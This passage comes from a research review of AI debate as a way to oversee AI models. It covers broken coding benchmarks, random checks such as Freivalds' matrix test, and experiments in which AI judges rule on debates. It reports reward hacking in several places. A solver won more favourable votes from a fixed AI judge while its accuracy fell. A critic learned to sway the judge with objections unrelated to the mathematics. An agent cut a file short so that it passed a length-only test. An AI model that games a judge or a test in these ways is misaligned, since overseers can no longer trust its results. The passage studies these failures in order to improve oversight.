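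Tests also reject correct programs. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that 55% of 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks had at least one test that would reject a correct repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had serious flaws in the tests or the description, although three experts had screened every problem beforehand. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails.

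These percentages count flawed tasks, not correct programs that failed. OpenAI also looked at the problems where such flaws are most likely. In SWE-Gym, 74% of the tasks that a small model never solved had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. The usual cause was missing context, which is also the problem with leaf claims that aren't self-contained. For one task, adding a sentence to the description raised the model's successes from zero to seven out of eight attempts.

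OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an AI-assisted review found 27.4% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks broken, and human engineers found 34.1% broken. Repairing a benchmark can change verdicts in both directions. After *CodeAssay* corrected its tests and task descriptions, 83 of 1,890 programs went from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass.

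### Tests chosen after seeing the program

People write benchmark tests before seeing the program being tested, a handicap that a debate would remove. In one DeepSWE task, an agent had to make a compressed file smaller than another. It cut its file off one byte short of the other's length, which left the file unreadable, but the tests only compared the lengths. An opponent who saw this could ask the judge to decompress the file.

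Yao and colleagues measured how much it helps to see the program. On three benchmarks, the method from *SWE-ABS*, which adds tests before anyone has submitted a program, caught 9.9% of the repairs that their full audit had found wrong. A reduced version of their own method, which examined up to three repairs per task and ran the resulting tests on all the others, caught 72.4%. However, the full audit had accepted about half of the repairs that this version rejected, mainly because the tasks were unclear.

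Tests written for one repair also caught many others, which shows that the repairs often shared the same flaws. A fixed set of tests therefore makes systematic errors, which training can teach an agent to exploit.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues looked for this effect by training a small model on tasks with original or audited tests, matched for difficulty. Removing tasks whose tests rejected correct repairs raised the model's scores on two other benchmarks by 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points. Adding tests that caught a quarter of the wrong repairs made no detectable difference. That result is weak evidence that false acceptances are harmless, because the new tests missed most of the wrong repairs and training lasted only 80 steps. The researchers cite other work in which systematic false acceptances caused training to stall or collapse.

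### Random checks with a known chance of finding an error

Random inputs can make tests harder to exploit, but they don't guarantee much by themselves. If half of all random lists have an even number of items, each list has about a 50% chance of exposing the median bug. A bug that affects only lists of exactly 4,096 items could go undetected through millions of random tests.

For some claims, a random check has a known minimum chance of exposing any error. The best-known example is Freivalds' check of a matrix product, which Zhang and colleagues used for the five quick tests in their paper on interactive proofs.

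Suppose a debater claims that *C* is the product of two *n*-by-*n* matrices, *A* and *B*. Multiplying them in the ordinary way takes about *n*³ multiplications. Instead, the judge's computer generates a random column *r* of *n* zeros and ones, each equally likely. It multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares the final column with *C* times *r*. That takes about 3*n*² multiplications, or three million instead of a billion when *n* is 1,000.

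If *C* is right, the two results always match. If *C* is wrong, the difference *D* = *AB* − *C* has at least one nonzero entry *d*. The check misses the error only if *D* times *r* is zero in every row. In the row that contains *d*, the result is *d* times one entry of *r*, plus terms from the other entries. Changing that entry from 0 to 1 changes the result by *d*, so it can't be zero in both cases. At least half of all possible columns therefore expose the error.

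For example, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the debater has written 51 instead of 50:

| Random column *r* | *A* × (*B* × *r*) | Debater's *C* × *r* | Error exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Yes |

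Each check misses a wrong product at most half the time, so ten independent checks all miss it at most once in 1,024 cases. This holds even if a debater designed the wrong product to pass, as long as the computer picks the columns after the debater has committed to *C*. A debater who knew that the column would be (1, 0) could put the error where the check would miss it.

The guarantee comes from the algebra of matrices, and most claims about software have no comparable check. The guarantee also assumes exact arithmetic, and rounding can make a right answer look wrong. Xie and colleagues removed 15 apparent bugs from their main count for that reason.

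### What a person still has to judge

Running the code can give the wrong verdict if the test's expected answer is wrong. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a benchmark test of an "is not one of" operator. The value 3 isn't in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the operator should return true, but the test expects false because its expected answer came from a version of the software with a bug. Xie and colleagues withdrew 125 of 729 apparent bugs because the expected answer was probably wrong. Nearly all of the 125 came from a single problem.

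Even a clear difference between two outputs may not show which program is wrong. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) compared AI repairs with the developers' own by running both. Yao and colleagues note that reviewers could confirm errors in only 28.6% of the differing repairs they examined, and couldn't decide about most of the rest. The task descriptions were sometimes too vague to establish what the program should do.

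People who know the software well may not agree on a standard either. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers of three projects to review AI repairs that had passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions, and some of their objections were about style. They also accepted only 68% of the human repairs that the projects had adopted.

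The judge must also be able to trust the machine that runs the test. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment on repairing PHP, a programming language, in which the repaired PHP program helped evaluate its own test results. Whoever runs the debate should therefore control the test environment and record which tests ran, since a skipped test can look like a pass. The environment must also match the one in dispute. In the pull-request example, a run with the documented version of the library wouldn't show what happens in a production system that uses another version.

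Finally, someone has to decide whether the test is relevant to the claim. An opponent could make the median function crash by giving it an empty list, but the author only promised that it would work for non-empty lists. Xie and colleagues discarded 1,094 programs from their list of suspected bugs because every input that made them fail broke the rules of the problem. They used a program to check those rules, which works when the problem states them precisely.

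With ordinary software, this takes judgment. Zhang, Xu and colleagues had two AI models decide whether a rejected repair was a reasonable reading of the task. When the models disagreed or were unsure, they usually debated, and after these debates they cleared the tests in 171 of 374 tasks. Two of the researchers also checked 45 test conditions that the models had flagged for relying on details the task left open, and both agreed with the models on 33.

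## Can an AI model stand in for the human judge?

When neither a proof nor a test run settles a leaf claim, a judge has to decide it. People can't always be the judge during training, because training takes far more verdicts than they can give. In a small 2026 experiment, the research group Arcadia Alignment needed verdicts on 50,000 versions of a debate for each question. At two minutes per verdict, one person would need about 1,670 hours, most of a working year, to judge every version for a single question, while an AI model did it for about $3.

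The material to judge is also getting longer. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that an AI agent's attempt at one task can run to millions of tokens (pieces of words). They expect that people will eventually stop judging individual outputs and will instead design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules.

A developer can train an AI model to imitate human judges, as Buhl and colleagues propose in their safety case sketch, or instruct an existing model to judge. The 2026 experiments used existing models and compared their verdicts with known answers, so they show how well AI models judge but not how closely a model can imitate a person.

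A model that imitates human judges adds its own errors to theirs. Suppose people systematically misjudge 1% of leaf claims, and the model disagrees with them on 2%. If every claim is either true or false, the model misjudges between 1% and 3%. It misjudges 1% if its disagreements include every claim that people get wrong, and 3% if they include none.

A low average error rate offers little protection, because the debaters train against the judge model and learn its weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues suspect that an AI trained long enough against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find flaws to exploit unless something counteracts this. They hope an opposing debater can counteract it.

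### Training with an AI judge

Kenton and colleagues tested that hope in August 2026. They looked for reward hacking, in which a model earns better verdicts without getting better at the task. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout. They trained a version of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, which at first solved slightly fewer of the competition-style mathematics problems than the judge but soon overtook it.

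The judge read the whole solution, with or without a critique, and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the share against. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that rewarded right answers directly.

Without a critic, the judge's votes became more favourable while the solutions became less accurate. With a critic, accuracy rose and then levelled off. These were the highest accuracies on problems the model hadn't trained on:

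| What determined the solver's reward | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI judge, solution only | 72.6% |
| AI judge, solution and critique | 74.7% |
| The right answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the AI judge and the right answers. Kenton and colleagues think the lasting accuracy matters more than the two-point gain. A developer without the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they can't know when to stop training.

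Debate didn't stop the judge from being exploited. The critic learned to find real gaps in solutions, but it also learned to persuade the judge in ways that had little to do with the mathematics. The training worked only with a word limit on critiques, and that limit may also have kept the critic from explaining subtle errors.

Kenton and colleagues accept some misleading critiques because the developer keeps only the solver's first answer after training. That reason doesn't apply when someone wants to rely on the debate's verdict, because an unfounded critique that convinces the judge makes the verdict wrong.

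The researchers weakened the judge by stopping the same model from reasoning before it answered and limiting its replies to under 50 words, which made it much easier to exploit. Letting the solver respond to the critique brought accuracy almost back to the level the normal judge had reached with a critique alone. Such a response had made no difference with the normal judge.

It was also hard to convince the judge of the truth. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict on both correct and incorrect solutions. The critic improved only slowly, although it could learn to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when that was its task.

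The judge's task was harder than checking a leaf claim. A flawed argument can still reach the right answer, so even after the critic exposed a flaw, the judge might have to solve the problem itself. A recursive debate could have required the judge to decide only whether the disputed step was valid.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, which also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker AI judge. The judge again worked from the debate, and accuracy was measured against known answers. The solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in the Wells experiment had nearly mastered its problems before training, whereas their own model still had much to learn about both solving and criticising.

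Arcadia Alignment explains that a solver can improve while the judge gets worse, because the verdicts only have to be informative on average. Suppose a critic has made the judge so suspicious that it accepts 30% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones. The solver is still three times as likely to succeed when it is right, but anyone who relied on these verdicts would reject 70% of the right solutions.

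### Choosing the best of many attempts

Arcadia Alignment simulated training without changing the debaters. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model, usually Qwen3.6-35B, read the whole exchange and estimated the probability that the solution was right. The 28 questions covered programming, the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and proofs in Lean. A program could check every answer, but the group used these checks only to measure accuracy.

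The method, best-of-*n* selection, draws *n* solutions at random from the pool and keeps the one the judge rates highest. If the pool has *N* solutions and a solution ranks *r*-th from the bottom, its chance of selection is

(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

With a pool of 50, raising *n* from 1 to 10 increases the top-rated solution's chance of being selected from 2% to about 18%. The same procedure can select critiques, but it keeps the one that most lowers the judge's rating. Raising *n* has an effect similar to more training because both make whatever the judge rewards more common.

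When the judge saw only the solution, selection improved accuracy on the visual puzzles by about 20 percentage points but reduced it on the programming questions, where the judge increasingly favoured wrong programs. Adding a critique countered this. A reply from the solver helped further with programs and puzzles but lowered accuracy on the Lean proofs, where letting the solver think for longer worked better than debate.

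In the Arcadia experiment, selecting the strongest critiques made no measurable difference over using ordinary ones. This seems to conflict with preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, in which a critic that didn't train alongside the solver was no better than no critic. One possible reason is that full training can change a solver far more than selecting from 50 attempts can, so a fixed critic may stop being effective. The Arcadia experiment was also too small to rule out a modest benefit from stronger critiques.

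Strong critiques did help with some programming questions. In those cases, the critic had worked out an input on which the program failed. A test run can settle that kind of leaf claim, so the debate could have ended there without relying on the AI judge's opinion.

### How able does the judge have to be?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, compared judges of different strengths without any training. A model solved a problem, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model read the full exchange and decided whether the solution was right. Programs or answer keys determined which solutions were correct. A month later, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added mathematics to the first paper's programming and logic problems.

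They scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything does badly. The table shows the scores out of 100:

| Problems | Debater / judge | Solution only | Solution and its author's defence | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 |
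| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

Elasky and colleagues compare debate with the solver's unopposed defence, and debate clearly helped in the first five rows. In the fifth, however, the judge did just as well with the solution alone, because the critic only corrected the errors that the solver's defence had caused. The weakest judge, in the last row, did better on mathematics without any argument.

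Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the judge has some minimum ability. Weaker judges tended to summarise the critique instead of checking it, and made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did check. In the May paper's sample of correct verdicts on programs, the judge gpt-oss-20B had done some checking of its own in 82% of cases after reading the solver's defence, but in only 31% after a debate.

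A judge can meet this minimum without being able to solve the problem itself. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that Gemini 3 Flash benefited greatly from debate on logic puzzles, though it could solve only 12.5% of them itself, while gpt-oss-20B didn't benefit on programming problems, though it could solve 59% of them. The critic must also be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and in the unsuccessful programming pairings the critic had almost no such advantage. The researchers tested only five pairs of models, so they couldn't separate these two conditions from general differences in ability.

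Even a judge that benefited could depend heavily on the critic. Qwen3.5-35B had a recall of about 88% when the critic was right and 47% when it was wrong. Some of that drop is probably because the problems critics get wrong are harder. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the improvement came from judges adopting the critic's verdict, despite instructions to check for themselves.

That would be more dangerous in an adversarial debate. Here the critic was free to agree with the solver and wasn't trained to win. A reader objected that this was closer to a grader with an assistant than to debate. Almost all of the benefit also came from the critic's first statement rather than from later replies.

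### Judges that already know the facts

Carro and colleagues gave AI judges the same kind of debates about scientific and technological developments that had improved people's accuracy. The judges read the full transcript and chose between two statements, one of which the researchers had again labeled true and the other false.

| AI judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
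| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain in accuracy and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Two other small models also became less accurate. Carro and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that debate helps weaker AI judges the way it helps people.

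The larger models were still far more accurate than the people, who were right 58% of the time after the main debates. The models had probably met the facts in their training data, so debate had few errors to correct. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether debate changes a model's judgments than about whether people or models make better judges. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that people were more accurate than AI judges in every format, but they used much older models and stories that the judges couldn't read.

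To create more room for correction, Carro and colleagues instructed the models to hold a general belief about each topic, which was false half the time. This lowered the five larger models' accuracy before the debate to between 50% and 54%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50% to 60% and GPT-4o's from 54% to 61%, but the other three models hardly changed. When Claude Sonnet 4's assigned belief was false, debate lowered its accuracy from 13% to 8%.

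These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told the model both to answer from its assigned point of view and to change its mind if the debate gave it strong reasons. A model that kept a false belief may have been following the first instruction rather than misjudging the arguments.

Using several copies of one model didn't solve the problem. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 26% of the time during discussion and a wrong one 18% of the time. In panels of seven judges drawn at random from five models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. But the researchers had also given those judges different invented backgrounds, so the benefit may not have come from the mix of models.

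### AI verdicts on single claims

Of these debate experiments, only Guan and Hou's had AI judges rule on leaf claims. They tested prover-estimator debate on questions about stories. The questions had known answers but the subclaims didn't, so Guan and Hou treated the AI judges' majority verdict as the truth. The experiment therefore can't show how often that verdict was wrong.

The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60% with no clear trend, although training was supposed to make its probabilities more accurate. The prover was supposed to learn to find the estimator's mistakes, but its average reward was usually negative and its behaviour barely changed from that of the untrained model. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better than the original one-billion-parameter model, even though the largest was trained for 120 rounds over four days.

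Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the theory. The theorems assume that the estimator can give good probabilities, that arguments are stable and that leaf verdicts are reliable, and none of these assumptions held in the experiment. The failure was in the training, where rewards that favour honest play in theory taught the models almost nothing.

They also call the failure structural rather than a matter of scale, which goes further than their evidence. They tested only small models in shallow debates, and list both as limitations. They didn't test obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol is meant to solve. Their first recommendation for future work is to write leaf claims that a program can check, and to measure how consistently AI judges rule on them, before training any debaters.

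Some related evidence comes from outside debate. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) had a model estimate whether an AI agent had completed a task. The model split "the agent succeeded" into subclaims that all had to be true, and found evidence for and against each one in the record of the agent's work. It then scored each leaf claim in a separate call, using the evidence and a shortened record, and multiplied the scores.

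With Qwen-3.8 27B as the judge, splitting the claim and scoring the parts separately gave an average gap of 9 to 13 percentage points between estimated and actual success rates on three sets of tasks. When the same model gave a single overall estimate, the gap was 18 to 49 points. Splitting the claim without scoring the parts separately helped very little.

But multiplying scores lowers the combined score even if the individual scores are inaccurate. Five leaf claims at 90% each give 59%, so an overconfident judge can look better calibrated without being better at telling true claims from false ones. The leaf method was better at separating successful attempts from failures on all three sets of tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol, but no better overall for Qwen. King and colleagues knew only whether the whole task had succeeded, so they couldn't tell which leaf scores were right.

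The error rate of AI judges on isolated leaf claims is therefore still unknown. To measure it, researchers would need to have people and an AI model judge the same claims, all with known answers. They could then separate human mistakes from the model's departures from human judgment. The claims would again have to come from trained debaters, who would look for claims the model gets wrong.
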